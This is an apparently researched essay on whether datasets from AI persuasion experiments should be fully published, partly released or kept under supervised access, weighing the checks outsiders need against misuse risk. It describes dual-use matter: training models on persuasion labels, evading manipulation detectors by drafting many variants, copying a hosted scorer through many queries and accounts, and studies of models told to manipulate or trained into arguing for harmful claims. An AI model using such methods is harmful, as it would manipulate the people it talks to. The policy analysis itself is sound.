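Persuasion for Good has been public for years, which has let other researchers extend its creators' analysis. The creators used 252 of the 1,017 dialogues to test whether ten persuasion strategies were linked to donations. In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, Petrova, Sokol and State (2026) had three open AI models label all 10,600 of the persuaders' messages with 41 strategies in 11 categories. The categories explained very little about who donated, with a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit that is 0 when a model predicts nothing) of about 0.015.

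Guilt was the exception among the individual strategies. In the 104 dialogues where the main labelling model found an attempt to induce guilt, 33% of people donated, compared with 56% in the rest. The gap was almost the same, at about 23 points, using the other two models' labels. People donated more often in dialogues with an offer to reciprocate, such as a promise to match the donation (72% compared with 52%).

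These results don't show that appealing to guilt makes people less likely to donate, since persuaders may try it only after someone has refused. The three models also labeled guilt differently, and only 16 dialogues got the label from all three. But anyone who doubts the labels can read those 16 dialogues, and Petrova and colleagues released their labels too.

The open data also allow a simpler check. Petrova and colleagues report an average donation of $2.17, about six times the 35 cents in the original paper, even though nobody could give more than their task payment. The raw file may include amounts that participants entered but could not give. Anyone can open the file and look, which would be impossible if the creators had published only averages.

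*How Do LLMs Persuade?* used the same dialogues to study when persuasion happens during a conversation. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that take as input a language model's internal activity as it processes text. The training data was about 100 conversations of each type written by GPT-4o, and the test data was Persuasion for Good and another set of AI-written dialogues. The probes were best at telling success from failure around the middle of the human conversations and in the last turn or two of the AI-written ones.

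This difference suggests that invented conversations are a poor guide to when real people are persuaded, so researchers need real ones to answer Costello's question about which reply changes someone's mind. The evidence has limits. In one conversation the probe misclassified a friendly goodbye as a sign of success, and the researchers used GPT-4.1 to write extra failed conversations because the real data contained too few. Persuasion for Good dialogues are also between two people, so conversations between a person and an AI may follow a different pattern.

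In *SafePersuasion*, Kong, Rahman and colleagues (2025) published a dataset that sorts persuasive techniques into rational persuasion and several kinds of manipulation. The three language models they tested had only moderate success in telling rational persuasion from manipulation. The researchers released the data so that others could build better manipulation detectors and tools that make online persuasion more transparent.

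None of this work needed AISI's conversations, which a supporter of withholding could count against publication, but this may only show that researchers study the data they can get. A stronger objection is that AISI can often answer the same questions better without publishing any text. Petrova and colleagues could find only a correlation between strategies and donations, whereas the 2025 AISI study assigned persuasion strategies at random and published the average effect of each. Instructions to use facts changed attitudes more than instructions to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values.

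### Whether defenders need the same labels

Talk2AI suggests using its data to detect fallacies and to train algorithms that forecast how persuasive a conversation will be. Such a forecast could be used to warn someone that a chatbot is about to change their mind. The chatbot could also use it to choose which of its drafts to send, which is how AISI's reward model worked. The same labels would train either system equally well, and the paper on probes accordingly describes AI persuasion as a dual-use capability.

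Another drawback of publishing a finished detector is that persuaders can test their messages against it. Suppose a detector catches 80% of manipulative messages, and a persuader drafts 12 versions of each reply. If the detector's mistakes are independent, the chance that it catches all 12 is 0.8 to the power of 12, or about 7%, so at least one version would get through about 93% of the time. The detector would probably catch all 12 more often than this because the drafts would be similar, but the persuader could keep writing new ones.

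Defenders also seem to need fewer outcome labels than persuaders do. Kong and colleagues labelled techniques, which doesn't require knowing whether a message changed anyone's mind. The probes learned from invented conversations and needed real outcomes only for testing. About a thousand dialogues were enough for a useful test. AISI's reward model, by contrast, learned from 56,283 labelled conversations. On this evidence, a full release would give persuaders a large training set, while defenders would mostly get a larger test set than they need.

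Detecting manipulation would also miss much of what worries AISI. The most effective method in its studies was to give people a lot of relevant facts, many of them true. The natural defence is to check them, which requires a record of what the AI claimed but not the outcome labels showing how far each listener's opinion moved. Those labels would still help defenders decide which messages to check first, since a false claim that persuades nobody does little harm.

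Full publication also puts participants' privacy at risk. The Talk2AI researchers say they anonymized all personal identifiers, but their sample records give a full date of birth alongside gender, household size, education and employment. Someone who knows a participant could probably recognize them from those details and then read four weeks of their conversations.

### Who keeps the know-how

Both AISI studies warn that persuasive AI could concentrate power. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* says that powerful actors with privileged access to persuasion training could gain a substantial advantage in shaping public opinion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* adds that the companies supplying the best models could gain power even if everyone had equal access, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. It also says that cheap,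 widely available AI could instead help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals.

Supporters of openness can use both studies to argue that researchers should publish their conversations, though neither study makes that argument. If researchers withhold the conversations, AISI still has them, and companies that run popular chatbots have far more conversations of their own. Training the reward model through OpenAI's service also meant sending the labelled conversations to OpenAI. OpenAI may not have kept them or used them for anything else, but a leading AI company has handled data that independent researchers can't see.

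The training results give this argument some support. The reward model helped the open Llama models far more than the commercial ones, so publishing the data might narrow the gap between people who depend on open models and people with access to the best models. Supporters of publication have in mind users such as tenants' associations, but supporters of withholding cite the same result as evidence of danger because they are concerned about influence operations.

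Most charities would gain little from the data, because they can already pay for a more persuasive model. Even without persuasion training, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the larger Llama model with the reward model. Much of the know-how is also public. Anyone who has read about the 2025 study knows that telling a model to use facts and evidence works better than telling it to use stories, and can apply this without seeing a transcript.

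Money and reach also matter more than a modest gain in skill. If an organization makes each of 1,000 conversations about a third more effective, as the reward model did for the Llama models, it adds about as much attitude change as 320 more conversations would at the old rate. That is a negligible number for a rival that can afford a million conversations. The 2026 study makes a similar point about online content in general, where the number of people who see a message varies far more than how persuasive it is.

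The argument is strongest for people whom the suppliers turn away. In 2024 Anthropic prohibited using Claude for political campaigning, lobbying and deceptive influence operations. Under a rule like that, a small campaign group with honest aims and a covert operation would both have to use an open model. Both would gain from published conversations, and researchers who offer them as a public download can't help one without helping the other.

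## The case for sharing in part or under supervision

Instead of releasing a whole dataset publicly, a team can publish some parts and withhold others, or let people work with the sensitive parts without giving them a copy. Supporters of this middle position accept that labelled conversations could train a persuasive AI, and also that outsiders need to check the findings. They therefore ask which part of the data each check requires, since few checks need tens of thousands of labelled conversations. Bucknall and Trager (2023) discuss the same idea for AI models in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, where outside researchers would get the minimum access their work requires.

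### What evaluation teams have shared

AISI already practises partial release. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, it published the data, code and computed measures, but included only 24 example conversations from the study's 18,978.

The examples are more useful than that ratio suggests. Even a dozen of the AI's conversations, at about 37 checkable claims each, would give an outsider more than 400 to check. But people usually choose examples to illustrate something, and the automated fact-checker may have been more or less accurate on these than on the rest. A random sample of the same size would be a fairer test of the fact-checker.

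Kobi Hackenburg, who led both AISI studies, also took part in a much fuller release. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues published the raw data for *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, along with the messages that GPT-4 and political communication experts had written. The *DebateGPT* project page of C4DT, a Swiss research centre, also offers the code and data from a study that compared GPT-4 with human debaters. Salvi, who led that study, lists a public dataset of 750 rows. AISI trained its reward model on 75 times that number of conversations, which may partly explain why the institute is more cautious.

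Thomas Costello's team put the conversations from its 2024 study of conspiracy beliefs on a browsable website. A reading list in Stetson University's *bots facts and persuasion* (2025) links to the conversations, the experimental materials and a live version of the chatbot. The website suits a curious reader better than someone assembling a training set, although a simple program could probably copy the pages. Communication researchers have since used the transcripts to study how participants pictured the chatbot, which a rating of attitude change doesn't record.

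Google DeepMind's release is narrower than its announcement might suggest. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model tried to influence their views on public policy, investments or food supplements. It had a hidden goal in two conditions, but was instructed to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt, in only one of them. A comparison group read information cards instead.

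King (2026) announced the study in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* and wrote that the company was releasing "all materials necessary" to run studies of the same kind. The paper on the study includes the information cards, the petitions, the survey questions, the definitions of eight manipulative techniques and a count of how many people changed their minds in each condition. It doesn't include transcripts, individual results or the instructions that told the model to manipulate. Nobody could repeat the experiment exactly without those instructions, so the company would have to release them in another document to keep King's promise. Akbulut and colleagues also "aim to publicly release" their data, but they don't specify whether this includes conversations.

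Journals offer another kind of limited access, because reviewers can examine material before the public sees it. The *Peer Review File* for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a 2025 paper in *Nature*, shows how patchy that examination can be. The reviewers had the prompts in a supplement and the scripts in an online repository. Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, who reviewed the paper together, found that the scripts reproduced the main results, but they didn't feel able to evaluate the most advanced analyses fully. Another reviewer had trouble downloading some scripts, and a third considered code review outside their expertise. A fourth asked the authors to put cleaned code, redacted prompts and anonymised data in a public repository, where more people could have checked the work.

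### Comparing the options

The table starts with material that a team can publish for everyone and ends with access that a host can limit or withdraw.

| What the team shares | Checks that survive | Training uses that survive | Who decides | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study materials only | Repeating the experiment | None | The team, once | New participants for every check |
| Summary measures and code | Recalculating the results | None that need text | The team, once | Errors in the measures stay hidden |
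| Labels without text | Recalculating persuasive effects | None | The team, once | No check on what anyone said |
| Text without labels | Counting and fact-checking claims | Imitation | The team, once | Removing personal details |
| Download after approval | All | All | The team or an archive, for each applicant | Vetting, and the risk of leaks |
| Analysis in a secure environment | Nearly all, if people can also read the text | Very little, if staff check what leaves | The host, for each project | Computing and staff time |
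| Questions to a hosted scoring model | Tests of the model, but not of the original results | Choosing between drafts, and copying the model | The host, for each user | Running and monitoring the service |

Study materials contain no conversations, so they offer nothing to train on, but they can still expose mistakes. The main text of DeepMind's paper gives the extra sum that Indian participants could invest as 180 rupees. The instructions in the appendix give it as 60, with 180 as the most that anyone could take home. The appendix also defines a strengthened belief as one that moved at least halfway from the participant's starting point to the end of the scale, so going from 60 to 75 out of 100 didn't count.

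Anyone who wants to go further has to rerun the experiment, which is expensive. AISI paid participants about £12 an hour, and a typical conversation in its 2026 study lasted around 14 minutes, so the participants' time in conversation alone would cost roughly £50,000. That excludes the professional canvassers, who earned £140 an hour.

Summary measures make some checks almost free. Among DeepMind's participants who started out preferring the other investment, 327 of 502 switched after talking with the model that had instructions to manipulate, compared with 153 of 435 who read the cards. The odds of switching are the number who switched divided by the number who didn't:

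327 / 175 = 1.87 and 153 / 282 = 0.54

Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.44, the figure in the paper. A reader can do this in a minute with a calculator, without learning anything about what the model said.

Readers would need more than a summary to verify another finding in the same paper. An AI judge found manipulative techniques in 30.3% of the model's messages when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it didn't. Yet the two versions were often about equally effective at changing people's minds. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that using more manipulation doesn't necessarily make a model more successful, which would matter to a regulator deciding what to prohibit.

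That conclusion depends partly on the judge's accuracy. The judge was right on about 95% of the clear examples that experts had labelled, but it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a harder set of messages that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Experts and laypeople also disagreed about the hard cases, so some of the human labels may be wrong too. Ordinary messages are probably easier to judge, but an outsider would have to read some of them to check.

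### Separating the text from the labels

Publishing the text without outcome labels looks like the safest option that reveals what people said. Outsiders could check the claims, and a persuader could use the text only for imitation, which added almost nothing in AISI's experiment. The labels could go in a separate file for people who want to recalculate the effects.

Even without conversation numbers, the transcripts would be hard to keep separate from the data AISI has already published. That data includes measures computed from the transcripts, presumably among them the lengths and claim counts that the 2026 paper analyses. If AISI later released the text, anyone could recompute those measures and look for the matching row.

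Suppose each row gives the topic, the number of turns, the length and the number of claims. The attitude experiments had ten topics, and conversations ran for two to ten turns. If there are also 100 distinguishable lengths and 20 possible claim counts, that makes

10 × 9 × 100 × 20 = 180,000

combinations for about 16,000 conversations. Real conversations would bunch together in the common combinations, but many would still be the only one of their kind, and a match would restore the label.

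A team can avoid this by publishing text and labels for different conversations. It could choose 500 conversations at random, release their text and delete their rows from the public data. That would be less than 1% of the number that trained AISI's reward model. If the team sampled evenly across the conditions being compared, 500 would also be enough to check whether the automated fact-checker was biased against some kinds of claim. This seems a better trade-off than 24 hand-picked examples, though protecting the participants would take more work.

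Removing details that could reveal who someone is (de-identification) is difficult in free text. A program can delete names and postcodes, but it may miss a phrase like "the only vet on the island", which also identifies one person. Someone has to read the conversations, and the more they remove, the less the text shows about why an argument worked.

Nai and Vargiu suggested that if privacy made it impossible to publish whole conversations from the *Nature* paper, publishing only the AI's part would still help. It would be nearly as good as the full text for checking facts, because the claims to be checked are the AI's. It wouldn't solve the privacy problem completely, since a persuasive chatbot tends to repeat what people tell it. For example, a reply that begins with sympathy for a mother's fourteen-month wait for a hip operation reveals much of what her daughter wrote. The AI's part would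 also be useful for training more persuasive AI if the labels stayed attached.

Researchers could also publish invented conversations, in which a second AI model plays the participant. These put nobody's privacy at risk and record no real attitude change, but they could be misleading. When DeepMind generated such conversations for its policy topics, the judge found manipulative techniques in 64.5% of messages from the model instructed to manipulate, more than double the rate with real people. Without those instructions, the rate was 22.3%, compared with 8.8% with real people. Akbulut and colleagues think simulated participants probably behave differently from real ones. Other researchers could use invented conversations to learn the data's format and test their code, but not to find out what happened in the experiment.

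### Licences and approved copies

Hosting sites make it easy to require people to fill in a form before downloading a dataset. The form for *Debatts-Data*, a collection of Chinese speech on Hugging Face, is typical. Applicants promise to use the data only for non-commercial research and education, and accept full responsibility for how they use it. Like a non-commercial licence, such a promise would do little to stop a covert influence operation.

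The form can also fail to control who gets the data. LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets for AI, has a collection of links to 2,700 hours of recorded debates. It limits access to people with academic or work email addresses "to ensure safety", but the recordings are also on Kaggle, another hosting site, and the Apache 2.0 licence lets recipients pass material on. The restriction may put off casual visitors, but staff at a political consultancy could use their work email addresses to get access.

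Proper vetting would work better. A host could ask who is paying for the research, require a university to sign the agreement and refuse applicants who give no reason for wanting labelled text. Approved applicants could run every check described so far, but they and anyone who obtained their copy could also use the data for every kind of training.

The number of copies matters here even if each recipient is careful. Suppose that a recipient has a 2% chance each year of losing control of the data, through theft, carelessness or a disgruntled assistant. With one recipient, the chance of a leak in the first year is 2%. With 50 independent recipients it is

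1 − 0.98^50 = 0.64

or 64%. The 2% is invented, but the pattern isn't reassuring for a dataset that many researchers want.

Cambridge Analytica is the best-known example of behavioural data leaking in this way. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, used a personality quiz to collect data on Facebook users and their friends, up to 87 million people by Facebook's estimate. He then broke Facebook's rules by passing data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook later demanded that the recipients delete the data, but it could not be sure they had. AI models have leaked too. In early 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted a copy for anyone to download.

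A host can give each recipient a slightly different version of the dataset, so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source. This should make approved researchers more careful, but it can't recover the data after a leak. Allowing downloads after approval therefore mostly delays the problem when the main danger of a dataset is that its publication can't be reversed.

### Sending the code to the data

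The alternative is to keep the data in one place. *Structured access* (2022), by Toby Shevlane, is the original argument for treating AI systems this way. The developer keeps the system and lets other people use it without handing it over. The developer has to limit what people can do with the system and stop them from getting around those limits by modifying it or working out how it was built. Shevlane's reason is that release can't be undone, which is also a reason to withhold transcripts.

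With a persuasion dataset, the researcher would send code to the host, who would run it on the full labelled conversations and return the results. Shevlane likewise suggests that developers could run outside researchers' tools on their models. OpenSAFELY, a system for analysing English health records, already works this way. Researchers write their code using dummy data, the system runs it on the real records, and staff check the results before releasing them.

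An applicant could send code that trains a persuasion model. The host can keep the model from getting out by limiting the size of the files it releases, since a table of results takes up a few kilobytes and a language model takes up gigabytes. A simple formula is harder to keep in. An applicant might ask how strongly each of 40 features of a message predicts attitude change, and the resulting 40 numbers would fit in a table and could be used to rank drafts. Social scientists routinely publish such tables. The host would have to accept this leak, which is probably small, given how little persuasion strategies explained about donations in Petrova and colleagues' analysis.

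Code alone can't determine whether a claim is true, so someone has to read the claim, look for sources and decide. A secure environment for persuasion data would therefore need a reading room, either physical or a remote desktop that blocks copying. Readers could still photograph the screen, which might expose an individual participant, but photographing 50,000 conversations would take a very long time.

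AISI has already run something like a reading room. The elite debaters it coached for the 2026 study read their labelled transcripts in two four-hour sessions, which the researchers monitored through a group chat. The debaters had written half of those conversations themselves, so this disclosed less than showing the transcripts to strangers would have. Still, the sessions suggest that AISI could let outsiders read labelled text under supervision if its policy allowed it.

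The argument for delay also supports supervised access more than simple withholding. Supervised access lets outsiders study how dangerous the data are, and the host can still publish the data later or close access if the results are alarming.

The Upworthy Research Archive shows how a host might release a dataset in stages. Upworthy, an American website known for its emotional headlines, tested several versions of each story's headline and picture and recorded how many readers clicked. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) prepared the archive and divided its 32,487 experiments into three parts. They released 4,873 for researchers to explore freely. They then opened another 22,743 to researchers who had written down in advance what they planned to test, and kept the remaining 4,871 in reserve.

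The Upworthy archive was released in stages to stop people from mistaking chance patterns for discoveries, not to keep the data from persuaders, and all of it is now public. But the same approach would suit a secure environment. Researchers could develop their code on a small public sample, register their plan and have the host run the code on the rest of the data. This would make the results more trustworthy and mean fewer copies of the data. The public sample would need to be a smaller share than Upworthy's exploratory 15%, because 15% of the conversations that trained AISI's reward model would be more than 8,400 labelled examples.

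### Answering questions about new messages

A host could also keep the data private and offer only a reward model trained on them, which would score any message users sent in. This wouldn't help anyone check the original experiment, but the model could run the email warnings that Finke had in mind. Researchers could also send in pairs of arguments that were identical except for a false figure in one of them, and see whether the model scored the false version higher. That would show whether training another model on its scores was likely to reward dishonesty.

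Persuaders could use the same service to choose between drafts, so the host would need to limit how many scores each user could get per day. AISI's method scored at least 12 drafts for every reply, so a conversation with six replies would need at least 72 scores. A limit of 200 a day would allow only two such conversations. That would frustrate an influence operation without much inconvenience to a researcher, who could score 1,000 arguments in five days.

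Copying the model is a more serious threat. A user can collect messages with their predicted scores and train another model to predict the same scores. *Structured access* recommends limiting the number of questions partly for this reason. At 200 questions a day, one user would need 100 days to collect 20,000 scores, but ten accounts could collect them in ten days. The limit therefore works only if the host knows who is behind each account.

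The copier might also need fewer examples than AISI did, because the model's predictions are less noisy than people's ratings. Suppose participants' ratings vary by about 20 points for reasons unrelated to the message. Averaging over 100 people reduces that variation to about 2 points, since the error shrinks with the square root of the number of people. A scoring model gives its estimate of the average in a single answer. The copy would inherit the model's mistakes, but it could still cost a persuader much less than paying participants.

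Companies already face such attempts. In early 2026 Google Cloud described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which could help someone reproduce the model's abilities. Google reported that it had identified and disrupted such attacks, and that they came from researchers and private companies around the world. A small institute hosting a persuasion model would not have Google's security staff, but it would have far fewer users to watch. At 200 questions a day, a single account would need more than 16 months to send that many prompts.

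The host can slow attempts to copy the scorer by giving less exact answers. A score from 1 to 100 carries up to 6.6 bits of information, while a rating of low, medium or high carries at most 1.6, which is enough for an email warning. Comparing a true argument with a false one requires finer scores, which the host could reserve for researchers it had vetted. Even with these limits, a secure environment seems a better option than a hosted scorer, which offers the least help with the questions that critics of withholding care about and creates a persuasion tool that somebody has to guard.

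### Who gets to decide

All the supervised options need somebody to approve applicants, and the obvious candidate is the team that owns the data, which creates a conflict of interest. Outsiders who suspected that AISI's automated fact-checker was biased would need AISI's permission to use the data to test it. Even if the institute tried to be fair, it might find it easier to trust applicants from universities it knew. *Structured access* acknowledges the wider problem that such arrangements concentrate power in whoever controls the system and can put academic laboratories at a disadvantage.

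*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the main earlier proposals for controlled release, including Shevlane's, leave the decisions to the developer. It proposes that regulators run the system instead, with different levels of access for people who are learning, exploring or doing advanced work.

The European Union has done something similar for behavioural data. Under the Digital Services Act, researchers can request internal data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. They apply to a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organization, are independent of commercial interests, have disclosed their funding and can keep the data secure. They must also make their results available free of charge. A platform can object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, and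 propose another way of meeting it, but the regulator decides. The rules implementing this system took effect in October 2025.

The law covers research into risks that large platforms pose in the EU, so it gives nobody a right to AISI's transcripts. But its approach would directly address the conflict of interest. The institute could hand the data and the job of approving access to a university archive or a panel that had no part in the experiments, and keep only the right to object. To do this, the institute would have to change its policy on transcripts.

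An independent gatekeeper can still be slow or unimaginative. Requiring applicants to belong to a research organization keeps out most impostors, but it also keeps out freelance journalists and amateurs who might have noticed something useful. Supervised access lets outsiders check the findings, but it leaves the know-how with those who already have it. The small charities and campaign groups that supporters of openness want to help would gain nothing, because they want to use a more persuasive AI, not audit one.

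There is little evidence about how well any of these arrangements work. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) argues that the effects of different kinds of access to AI models are poorly understood, which makes it hard to govern access responsibly. Access to persuasion datasets has had even less attention. A host could start to provide some evidence by publishing a list of every application, with the decision, the reason and the time it took. Anyone could then see if, for example, researchers with connections to the institute were approved in two weeks while its critics waited six months.

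## How much persuasive skill a public dataset adds

The risk of publishing a persuasion dataset depends largely on how much more persuasive it would make a model. In the most direct test of this, in 2026, Dalmiere and colleagues trained a small open model on Anthropic's published arguments and ratings, then measured how much its texts changed American adults' opinions. The model became more persuasive after learning to imitate the arguments, but further training on the ratings made no measurable difference. In AISI's tests with its own conversations, by contrast, training on outcome labels helped and imitation did not.

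### A test of Anthropic's dataset

The 835 participants first gave their age, education, political leaning and a value that mattered to them. They then considered ten issues, such as whether Washington, DC and Puerto Rico should become states and whether the penny should stay in circulation. For each issue, they rated their agreement with a statement, spent at least 45 seconds reading a text and rated their agreement again. The outcome was each person's average change in agreement across the ten issues.

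Dalmiere and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to a single source for all ten texts. A control group read only the statement. Everyone else read arguments adapted to their profile by either GPT-4 or an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at one of three stages of its training.

| Source of the texts | Participants | Average attitude change |
|---|---|---|
| The statement alone | 156 | 0.056 |
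| Llama, trained on conspiracy texts | 164 | 0.103 |
| The same model after imitating Anthropic's arguments | 175 | 0.178 |
| The same model after imitation and preference optimization | 176 | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 |

Imitation increased the average change by about three-quarters, from 0.103 to 0.178. The gain is 0.30 standard deviations (Cohen's d), so the average reader of the imitation-trained model changed their views more than about 62% of the earlier version's readers did. The paper doesn't give the range of the agreement scale. If it ran from 1 to 5, like the scale for political leaning, imitation added about 2 points on a 100-point scale, close to the 2.32 points that AISI's reward model added to its Llama models.

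The improvement also carried over to new subjects. Anthropic's 56 claims concern emerging questions such as the regulation of AI companions, while most of the ten test issues, including statehood and the size of the Supreme Court, are very different. The model therefore seems to have learned something about writing arguments in general.

Only preference optimization used the human ratings, and it added 0.007, or 0.03 standard deviations. If this result is taken at face value, Anthropic could have withheld every rating and still released nearly everything that helped the model.

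But the experiment was too small to show that the ratings were useless. The group sizes and standard deviations give a 95% margin of error of about 0.05 either way, so preference optimization could have added as much as 0.06, which is most of what imitation added. Dalmiere and colleagues point out more generally that failing to find a difference doesn't establish that two models are equally persuasive.

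### What else could explain the gain from imitation

The study was not preregistered. Dalmiere and colleagues call this an oversight and say they settled their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. If they did, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A gap this large would appear in about six of every 1,000 such experiments if imitation had no effect.

A bigger problem is that the model had already learned to write like conspiracy websites before its persuasion training. No group read texts from a model with persuasion training alone, or from the ordinary chat version of Llama. Imitation may have helped mainly by teaching a damaged model to write normal arguments again. If so, a developer who started with the ordinary version would gain less, perhaps nothing.

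The experiment also can't show how much of the improvement came from learning to persuade and how much from learning to write like a better model. Claude models probably wrote about 87% of the arguments that the Llama model imitated from Anthropic's dataset. Training on Claude's essays about subjects with nothing to argue about might have helped just as much. Testing this would have required one more group of participants.

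The models may not have had the same instructions either. An appendix lists the instructions the researchers gave each model when an AI judge checked its text for coherence. They told the conspiracy-trained model to be a helpful assistant that gives informative answers, but told the models trained for persuasion to make any text more persuasive. The paper doesn't state which instructions produced the texts that participants read. If the researchers used the same ones there, the gain of 0.30 standard deviations combines the effects of training and of asking for persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, changing the instructions alone made a difference of up to 2.3 points.

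GPT-4's result is also odd. Its texts did no better than a single sentence stating the claim, and the conspiracy-trained Llama model scored almost twice as high. Dalmiere and colleagues suggest that a general-purpose model isn't persuasive without personalization or a carefully designed prompt, but they report that GPT-4 had each reader's profile and instructions to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, people who read one 200-word message from GPT-4o ended up 6.1 points closer to the message's position than a control group. Something about the GPT-4 texts or the way Dalmiere and colleagues measured change probably hid an effect that other researchers have found, and it could also have distorted their other comparisons.

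A follow-up analysis estimates the effects separately for people with low, typical and high initial agreement. At the typical level, it puts the preference-optimized model 0.121 below the imitation-trained one and GPT-4 0.127 above the control text, even though the group averages in both comparisons are almost identical. These estimates may contain a mistake, which anyone can check by rerunning the analysis on the public replication data. The estimate for imitation does match the averages. Imitation added an estimated 0.146 among people who initially agreed least and only 0.019 among those who agreed most, who had less room to move.

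The study may underestimate the gains because the researchers trained several variants at each stage and had the AI judge choose among them for coherence, not persuasiveness. Someone who tested the variants on people and kept the most persuasive might see larger gains.

This is reasonable evidence that imitation made this model more persuasive, but weak evidence that the same data would improve a model someone would choose for a campaign.

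### Gains that nobody tested on an audience

Other researchers have trained models on public arguments, but most measured something other than attitude change. In *OpenDebateEvidence*, Roush, Shabazz and colleagues (2024) released more than 3.5 million evidence documents that American school and college debaters had prepared on debate topics from 2014 to 2022. Debaters label each document with a short summary slanted towards their case. Roush and colleagues trained models to write such summaries, compared the results with the debaters' wording, and had GPT-4o rate from 1 to 10 how well the models' summaries supported the argument.

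An 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 7.0 to 7.8 after training on a million examples, and a 70-billion-parameter version improved from 7.5 to 8.1. But Claude scored 7.8 without this training, so the million examples only brought the small model level with a commercial one. Nobody tested whether the summaries persuaded people, so the collection provides no evidence so far that debate material makes a model better at changing minds.

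*A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation* (2024) aimed to make models commit fewer logical fallacies. Human judges, with three assessments of each sample, rated arguments from models trained by preference optimization above those from a model trained only to imitate. This gives some support to the view that models learn more from comparisons between texts than from the texts alone. However, the judges were rating quality, and people can rate an argument highly without changing their opinion. In a further comparison judged by GPT-4, only one of the preference methods beat imitation for both models tested.

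*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a larger gain. A model arguing for one side convinced its judge 52% of the time after full training, compared with 36% after imitation alone. But the judge was another AI model, and a model can learn to exploit an AI judge's habits without learning what persuades people. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), Cheng and You turned datasets of human persuasion into simulated settings where small models could practise. The same caution applies to that work.

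Dalmiere and colleagues describe two more results. In one, a small model trained on PersuasionArena's pairs of tweets outdid GPT-4 at making tweets more persuasive, but the pairs were labeled by likes. In the other, a charity chatbot from 2022 with no more than 500 million parameters reached a donation rate of 67%. That figure can't show how much the training added without the same chatbot's donation rate before training.

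Training can also make a model attempt persuasion more often, whether or not it becomes more persuasive. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on harmless persuasive text. The model's rate of attempted persuasion rose from 23% to 59% on conspiracy topics and from 59% to 72% on harmless matters of opinion. It also began to argue for plainly harmful claims, in 4% of cases. The trained model often took a firm side where it had not before.

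Something similar may have happened in the experiment on Anthropic's data. A text that takes a position will probably move readers more than one that lists considerations on both sides, even if its arguments are no better. A developer can usually get a cooperative model to take a position just by asking, so this part of the gain would be of little use to a persuader.

### How many readers a label needs

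Ratings might not help because they contain too little information about the arguments. Suppose an argument's true effect is the average change in opinion it would produce in a very large audience, on a 100-point scale, and that true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points across arguments. Suppose also that individual readers' changes in response to the same argument have a standard deviation of 15 points, because some readers are stubborn, some are distracted and some were about to change their minds anyway.

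The reliability of a label is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between arguments. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and averaging over n readers divides the readers' part of it by n:

reliability = 2² / (2² + 15²/n)

With three readers per argument, differences between the arguments would account for 4 / (4 + 75), or about 5%, of the variation in scores. The other 95% would reflect who happened to read each argument. With 300 readers, the share due to the arguments would rise to 4 / (4 + 0.75), or about 84%.

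The inputs are invented but realistic. The standard errors in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* imply that individual changes vary by about 16 points, after accounting for people's initial opinions. The 2-point figure is harder to check, but it is about equal to the difference between the study's most effective instructions and its basic ones.

The table gives the reliability for different numbers of readers. It also shows how often the higher-scoring of two arguments would be the better one, if both kinds of variation follow a bell curve.

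| Readers per argument | Reliability | Higher-scoring argument is truly better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 54% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 57% |
| 57 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 300 | 0.84 | 87% |

The top two rows of the table are real datasets. Anthropic used three readers per argument and reported 3,832 participants, about as many as its dataset has rows, so nearly every rating probably came from a different person. That means nobody can correct for readers who change their ratings easily, which would be possible if each person had rated several arguments.

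The preference pairs that Dalmiere and colleagues built compare single readings, which puts them in the top row of the table. Keeping only the pairs with a clear gap still leaves many wrong labels. Even when the gap between two readers is twice its standard deviation, the apparent winner is the better argument only about 60% of the time, so a model trained on such pairs would learn from labels that are wrong about 40% of the time.

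A delta on ChangeMyView also records one person's reaction. Chen and colleagues made these labels cleaner by using only posts where a direct reply had earned the delta, excluding those where it came after further discussion. This left 2,262 posts and tied each success to a single argument. Each label still came from one person, so an argument that persuaded the poster might have failed with many others.

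Adding people can't easily improve the labels for conversations, because no two people have the same conversation. AISI's conversations each had one persuadee, as did those in Persuasion for Good. More readers would improve the labels for fixed arguments, but giving about 1,300 arguments 300 readers each would take nearly 400,000 readings, a hundred times as many as Anthropic collected.

Advertising platforms can average over far more people. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how Meta used click rates, which count everyone who saw each ad, to train a model to write ads. The paper argues that a click rate is less noisy than a label from a handful of annotators. Meta's reward model picked the ad with the higher click rate in only about 57% of unseen pairs, but the company still considered it good enough to train with. A label or predictor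 can therefore be unreliable in any single case and still be useful across many cases.

### Why labels helped in one experiment and not the other

Noise in each label can't be the whole explanation, because AISI's labels were at least as noisy as Anthropic's and still produced a better persuader. AISI had many more labels, and a reward model can learn a feature from noisy scores if thousands of texts share it.

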